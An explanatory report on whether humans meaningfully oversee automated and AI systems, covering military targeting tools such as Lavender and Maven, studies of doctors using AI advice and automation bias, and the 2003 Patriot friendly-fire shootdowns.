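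That comparison is probably too favourable. A month earlier, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London had reported that 20% to 40% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones reached their targets. Against this baseline, guidance would multiply the success rate by about two and a half instead of five. The improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain because neither figure comes from a controlled trial and pilots may save guided drones for targets that are easy to see.

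These drones were still rare when Bondar wrote. By her count, about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI functions. Deliveries then grew quickly, and in July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

Letting software find the target as well would be a much larger step. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and commands, and jammers cannot affect it, so the pilot stays in control to the end. It limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but its popularity shows that jamming does not always force an army to automate.

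### Crews far from the battlefield

Choosing a target for a remotely piloted aircraft such as the American Reaper may involve no automation. *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* (Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues, 2021) puts remote control at the non-autonomous end of its scale. A pilot and a sensor operator, often in Nevada, fly the aircraft by satellite and watch its video along with analysts elsewhere. After a commander authorises a strike, the pilot releases the missile, and the sensor operator keeps a laser on the target until impact. During part of the missile's flight, the sensor operator can steer it into open ground by moving the laser if a child walks into view.

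The satellite link delays the remote crew's video and commands by a second or more, so a second crew near the runway usually handles take-off and landing. The remote crew is in no danger, so it can wait, and it can follow one person for days. But it sees the scene only from above, through a camera with a narrow field of view, and can't ask anyone on the street what is going on.

More time to watch doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In August 2021 American personnel followed a Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours, wrongly decided that its driver was preparing a bombing, and killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. He worked for an aid organisation. People made every important decision in the strike, and an Air Force review blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one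 already believes.

### Lavender and the war in Gaza

Targeting software is used earlier, when an army decides whom or what to attack. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* therefore treats it as a separate technology from autonomous weapons, though both affect people's decisions about the use of force.

The best-known example is Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two outlets in Israel, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. The officers said the army allowed wide use of its output after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the time. One officer reported spending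 about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking only the target's sex would have caught few of these errors, because most of the people wrongly listed were presumably men too. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

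The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. In both accounts, software organises the information and a person approves the target, but the accounts conflict over whether the software picked out the names and how much the person checked. The officers' testimony is detailed, and several described the same practice, but no outside body has examined the system's records.

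### Maven and the war with Iran

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to sort through drone video. It now combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data in one display. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven can also identify the unit best placed to strike a target and propose a route and a weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders had previously consulted eight or nine systems to do this.

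Maven speeds up a procedure that involves many people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists the steps. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places nobody may strike, such as schools. Specialists match targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units that will attack.

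The United States first used this software on such a scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to the White House, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools let his staff sift through data in seconds and let leaders decide faster than the enemy could react.

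Reporters disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the Pentagon added to Maven in late 2024. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One describes it as an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not recommend targets itself. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude scans and summarises documents. The roughly 1,000 suggestions may have come from Maven as a whole.

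### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children. By mid-September the US government had not directly accepted responsibility or released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The UN-backed experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected their report.

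Most accounts attribute the strike to outdated information. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. American target data did not reflect the change. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not share data with each other.

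The role of AI is less clear. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately, but he says it is unclear whether AI contributed to the strike. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that people had built the list over decades and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude selected the school, and the Pentagon has not disclosed whether Maven carried the old entry into the strike plan.

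Defense One argues that planners acquired targets faster than they could verify them. This may be true of the campaign, but it doesn't fully explain Minab, because the mistake had apparently gone uncorrected for about ten years before there was any time pressure. Albergotti draws nearly the opposite lesson, that software comparing old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, could have found the school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these views. AI can make such failures worse even if it didn't create the faulty intelligence, since a faster system can act on more of the errors already in its data.

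### Is there a human in the loop?

Lavender and Maven have a human in the loop, as defined here, because nobody attacks a target unless an officer approves it. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains no general requirement for a human in the loop, though many officials believe it does. American commanders in the Iran war nevertheless maintained that people made the final decisions.

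Critics accept that a person gives approval but doubt that this approval amounts to control. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" if officers simply trust the machine. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026. The 20-second reviews that the Israeli officer described are the clearest example of what they fear. The United States has not published comparable review times for Maven.

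Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that oversight may be illusory when a person relies on the same inputs as the machine. Giving officers more time would not solve that problem. An officer who checks a proposed target against the database that produced it will find that the two agree. By Albergotti's account, the reviewers of the Minab target list had little reason for doubt unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs a second source of information and the time and authority to use it.

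The reviewer's importance also depends on how good the software's proposals are. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures predate the Iran war and cover only object recognition. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the results of strikes and found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose after the software was introduced, although the timing alone cannot show that the software was responsible.

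## Does a human check make decisions better?

Utah's prescription pilots and the Maven targeting system both rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. But a person can also add mistakes by rejecting correct output. To find out whether a check helps, researchers have to compare how well people and the machine each do alone with how well they do together.

### Better than a person, worse than the best

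*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. It reports them as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of the two alone, whether that was the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Statisticians usually call an effect of −0.23 small.

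If a hospital has to leave the decision to a doctor, it only needs to compare people using AI advice with people alone, and that comparison favours AI advice. If it could let software decide, it also needs to know what the doctor adds, which depends heavily on whether people or the AI are better at the task. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

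Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this explanation.

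The result also depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making an image, they did slightly better (*g* = 0.19). That gain comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. A likely reason for the difference is that people and AI can divide the work of writing a document, whereas in most decision tasks each makes the whole decision and the person then picks an answer. Approving a prescription or an air strike is a decision task of this kind.

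Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, yet the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and the authors checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

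Comparing a human-machine team with the better of the two working alone is slightly unfair to the team, because researchers identify the better performer after seeing the scores, whereas a hospital has to choose beforehand. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any one hospital or army.

### Doctors with AI advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how doctors use an AI's opinion, in which 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Some X-rays came with the AI's estimate of how likely a disease was, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, judged against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

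Seeing the AI's estimate moved the radiologists towards it but did not make them more accurate on average. It made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

More information can't make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse, so the radiologists must have used it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two opinions as independent although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, and a faint shadow raises the odds of disease to three to one, a probability of 75%. The AI also reports three to one, based on the same shadow. A radiologist who treated the two opinions as independent would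 combine them into odds of nine to one, a probability of 90%, when the shared evidence justifies little more than 75%.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should let the AI decide some cases alone and give most others to a radiologist who does not see the AI's estimate. Few cases should go to a radiologist who has the AI's help, though that would change if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly.

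A trial of a language model produced the same result more strongly. In late 2023, for *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal reference works. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had carefully prepared, scored 92%. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since the model is long out of date and more than half the doctors had used it less than once a month.

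A trial of 92 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested the decisions that follow a diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions than those without it and spent more time on each case, according to Mitchell (2025) in *Better Together*, a statement from one of the hospitals involved. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

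Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close the gap by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. They set up GPT-4 to assess each case, compare its assessment with the doctor's, and point out where the two disagreed. Among 70 doctors, those using conventional resources scored 75%. The score was 82% when the AI gave its opinion after the doctor and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section, though the abstract gives 90%. The new procedure removed most of the gap, but the doctors still did not score higher than the AI alone.

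In two trials from 2026, people did better with AI advice, but the results look less successful when compared with the AI alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on multiple-choice questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

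In the second trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance corrected 9.1% of 5,264 readings of lung tissue and made 0.6% of them worse. The software's answer was wrong in 2.3% of readings, while the readers were wrong in almost 9% even with its help.

The table lists these results. The scores measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. The figures for the lung trial and the AI's score in the dermatology trial are calculated from counts in the papers.

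| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases, 2023 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosing written cases, 2024–25 (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |
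| Reading lung tissue (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*) | 83% | 98% | 91% |

The medical rows do not justify letting software diagnose patients alone. Goh and colleagues warn against this because doctors had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts. The scores also count every error equally, so they would not show whether doctors were catching the few errors that could kill a patient.

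*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study closer to ordinary practice, in which 13 Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients aloud. They held 260 consultations, some with an AI that listened and made suggestions and the rest without it. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the AI took 10.7% longer. Doctors working without the AI were not allowed to look anything up, which probably exaggerates its benefit. At least one author is affiliated with the AI's manufacturer.

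### The case for supervised AI in radiology

A November 2026 review is more favourable to human supervision. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) examined 21 studies and concluded that the evidence supports AI only as a supervised tool. Most people reading the scans did better with AI assistance, especially the less experienced. In one study, general physicians found 60% of lung cancers on X-rays with AI assistance, up from 47% without it.

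Some of the software in the review was also clearly worse than a specialist. In a French study of 94 patients, a radiologist found 92% of fractures and the software 82%, and the radiologist raised fewer false alarms. Poor image quality made one program for prostate scans less accurate but did not make radiologists less accurate. These are good reasons to have a radiologist check those programs, and they fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people help when they are better than the machine.

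The general conclusion is harder to support. Of the 21 studies, 11 compared AI alone with people or with a standard set by experts, six compared people with and without AI, and only four made both comparisons. In one of these four, on fractures in 969 patients, radiologists with AI were 97.6% accurate and the two programs alone were about 92% accurate, so a radiologist's check evidently helped. Emergency physicians alone were 93% accurate, barely better than the software, so a check by one of them might have added much less.

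The review's only randomised trial, of 80,033 women in Swedish breast screening, reduced human checking. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, AI sorted the mammograms so that most needed only one reader. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44.3%, and they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the normal procedure. The trial supports replacing the second reader in many cases, but did not test removing both readers.

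Writing a radiology report is closer to a creation task, and here humans and AI did well together. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, followed 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Junior radiologists who edited an AI's draft produced better reports than colleagues who wrote their own, and took 121 seconds instead of 148. At least three of the expert judges preferred the edited report to the unaided one in 54.3% of cases. They preferred the AI's unedited draft in only 30.4%, so the editing improved the reports.

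### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, despite having information that should raise doubt. It can lead to errors of commission, such as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because software suggested it, and errors of omission, such as when a radiologist passes over a tumour because the software did not mark it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had invented the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital would probably notice, however, if a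 real product were wrong 30% of the time.

Making an automated system more reliable may make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care research, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, and become less vigilant over time.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free advice. These scores cover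 all six cases, so the gap on the three with flawed advice was probably larger.

No group in that trial worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. An earlier experiment with 223 health professionals suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that incorrect AI recommendations lowered their accuracy to well below its normal level. The review also notes that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

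Explanations can make a machine's wrong answer more convincing, so adding them is not a sure remedy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they received advice from a systematically biased AI, and was 63.9% when explanations were added, which was not a significant improvement. Chanda and colleagues found something similar with citations. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors who saw no support for the AI in the cited sources kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought a source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

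A more specific warning did help in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 doctors who received ChatGPT advice that was wrong in half the cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of how reliable its advice on each case seemed. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The ratings came from three other language models, so these doctors were still partly relying on AI to judge when ChatGPT might be wrong.

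### Wrongful overrides and shared errors

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, gets most of the attention, but people also reject correct advice. Two rates therefore describe a reviewer's performance: the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the wrongful override rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

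In the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The doctors still reached the right answer in 31 of these, a catch rate of 34%. The AI was right in the other 644, and the doctors reached a wrong answer in 67 of these, a wrongful override rate of 10%. Although the second rate is much lower, there were more than twice as many wrongful overrides as catches because the AI was right seven times as often as it was wrong. A check on a more accurate machine therefore needs a lower wrongful override rate to be worth having.

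People wrongly override automated systems in war too. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the Aegis system on the American cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment and shot it down. The Patriot accidents of 2003 were closer to automation bias, because an automated aid made an error and the units' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

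A human reviewer is also less useful if they find the same cases difficult as the machine does. Suppose software misses 5% of tumours. If a radiologist independently misses 20% of those, 1% of all tumours escape both. But if those tumours are hard for anyone to see and the radiologist misses 80% of them, 4% escape both. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues report a study of 540 mammograms in which an AI and at least 73 radiologists agreed almost completely about which cases were difficult. Agreeing about difficulty doesn't mean making the same errors, though. In the harder cases, the AI found 81.1% of the cancers and the radiologists found 67.6%.

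People and machines can also influence each other until their opinions are no longer independent. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it leaned towards that answer anyway. If the AI repeats a doctor's own opinion, the doctor may mistake it for confirmation.

### Lack of time

AI often changes how people divide their checking time. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues describe a South Korean study of 18,680 chest X-rays, in which radiologists took an average of 14.8 seconds per X-ray without AI and 13.3 seconds with it. They saved all of this time on X-rays that the software classified as normal, where the average fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. This is sensible if the software misses very little, but it leaves radiologists the least time to find what the software has missed.

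A short review can still be a good one. These radiologists spent less time on an X-ray than the 20 seconds per target that an Israeli officer described for Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues consider that reporting probably incorrect. But a radiologist has the X-ray and is trained to read it quickly, whereas an officer who sees only a name and a score has little to examine.

### An aircraft identification test in nine countries

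Most experiments on automation bias involve doctors or pilots. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a military task on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

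People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. People with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial grasp of a subject overestimate their understanding. An army that gives its operators only a short introduction to AI could therefore make automation bias worse.

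The participants were civilians answering a survey, and later work suggests that military personnel may perform differently. Horowitz and Kahn argue that using civilians is acceptable because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

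Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training may be responsible, but they can't prove it, because the cadets differ from the public in other ways and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Half of the cadets who completed it finished within 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The results are encouraging about trained officers, but they are weak evidence of how the same officers would behave during an attack.

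### Is human oversight only symbolic?

In June 2026 Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that human oversight of medical AI is more symbolic than real and "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals" (summarised and quoted in Pakenham-Walsh 2026). They give three reasons. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning the AI properly. AI can spread existing inequalities on a much larger scale than any one doctor could. And a single reviewer, whom the rules assume to be neutral, may not notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

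The trials support the first reason, though "symbolic" is slightly too strong, because the dermatologists did poorly but still caught a third of the AI's errors. The point about inequality applies even when reviewers are careful. A doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot tell that a program misses a disease twice as often in one group as in another. Someone has to compare the results of many patients to find that out.

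Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore propose giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems and making the organisations that build and use them bear more of the liability. They also propose that clinicians treat AI output as one input to a discussion.

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen are more hopeful about the individual reviewer. In an *npj Digital Medicine* commentary summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*, they agree that involving a clinician is not enough. But they think human judgment can protect patients if the reviewer knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. Hospitals would have to plan for all four from when they buy a system until they retire it.

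Many failures happen because these conditions are missing. A doctor with 200 results to sign before lunch lacks time, and a junior officer who would have to contradict a general lacks authority. But meeting the conditions is probably not enough. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on AI, had more than 12 minutes per case, and were free to ignore ChatGPT, but errors in its advice still lowered their scores.

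Those doctors lacked a reason to doubt a particular piece of advice. The traffic light gave doctors such a reason in the later trial, and the clinical history gave radiologists information that the AI did not have. A reviewer also needs evidence from outside the system they are checking, as with the Minab target list.

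## Can a human supervisor intervene in time?

A person on the loop can prevent harm only by noticing that the machine is making a mistake, working out what is wrong and stopping it. All three steps have to fit into the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

The table applies this to three examples. A Patriot air-defence crew's display shows a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. A pump gives too much anaesthetic to a patient who is breathing unaided, and the patient stops breathing. Software renews 200 prescriptions overnight, including one for a medicine a patient should no longer take.

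| | Air defence | Anaesthetic | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until harm | About a minute | One to several minutes, depending on how much oxygen the patient breathed beforehand | Usually days or weeks |
| Noticing | The display shows a threat, and nothing marks it as doubtful | An alarm sounds, often tens of seconds after oxygen starts to fall | Somebody has to read the records, which takes over three hours at a minute each |
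| Understanding | The crew has to compare the symbol with flight plans and radio reports | Too much drug, a blocked airway and a loose sensor can look alike | The doctor may need the patient's history |
| Acting | Seconds, to hold fire or abort the missile | Seconds, to stop the pump and start helping the patient breathe | Minutes, to phone the pharmacy or the patient |

Acting is the easy part in all three cases. The Patriot crew is likely to run out of time while trying to understand what it sees. The anaesthetist has a better chance, because an alarm alerts them to the problem and they have been watching the patient since the start. The doctor has plenty of time, but nothing draws attention to the one bad renewal, so the extra days help only if somebody looks for it.

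The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the speed of a failure should determine how it is handled. If operators can leave a process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, they need responses they have practised until they can carry them out without thinking. If a failure takes only a few seconds, a machine has to respond. Where no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought that nobody should build the process.

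### Why supervisors lose track

Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators had gone from controlling the process to watching a computer control it. Citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer step around a dial and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the next. "Cannot" is therefore a little strong, but a real fault may come once in months, far less often than Mackworth's signals, which came every few minutes.

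An alarm can monitor the system in place of a person, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An alarm also does little to help the operator understand the fault. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor startled by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

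In 1995 the engineers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people take over when automation fails. They used a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, made more or less of the decision. When the program failed, people who had lost awareness of the situation took longer to decide for themselves, and how much control they had kept made a large difference to the delay. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that, in a task that changed as people worked on it, they recovered less well from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the actions for them.

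A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Linda Onnasch, found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as everything worked, but made people worse at handling failures. This decline was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. A designer who wants a supervisor to take over in an emergency therefore has a reason to leave that person some of the decisions in normal operation, even if the machine would decide better.

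Automation can also hide a fault until it is too late to correct. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, give the example of an unmanned boat with seaweed in its propeller. The software raises engine power to hold the boat's position, so everything looks normal until the engine reaches full power. They want such systems to show the operator how much the software is compensating.

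### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the history of Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and studied the shootdowns for the Army. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, but Patriot operates among many friendly and civilian aircraft. The Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for an operator to approve firing.

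The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that these criteria covered missiles from all over the world and should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq had. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit.

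The crew had about one minute to decide. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot, though the firing mode isn't given. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

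According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications and identification procedures.

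After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. In April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

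The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew it had fired at an aircraft. The accounts differ over what the radar had detected, but in both, several people believed there was a missile when there was none. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this judgement relied on hindsight. The safeguard of keeping the launchers on standby had also changed the effect of the officer's order. "Ready" now amounted to permission to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

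The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, clearly succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of its 11 engagements because real targets were so rare. A crew member who trusted the system because it was almost always right about aircraft would have been wrong to trust it equally when it reported a missile.

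The crews had not prepared for this kind of doubt. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the Army's inquiry, which criticised rote drills and said the system was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it detected, but the training did not cover this.

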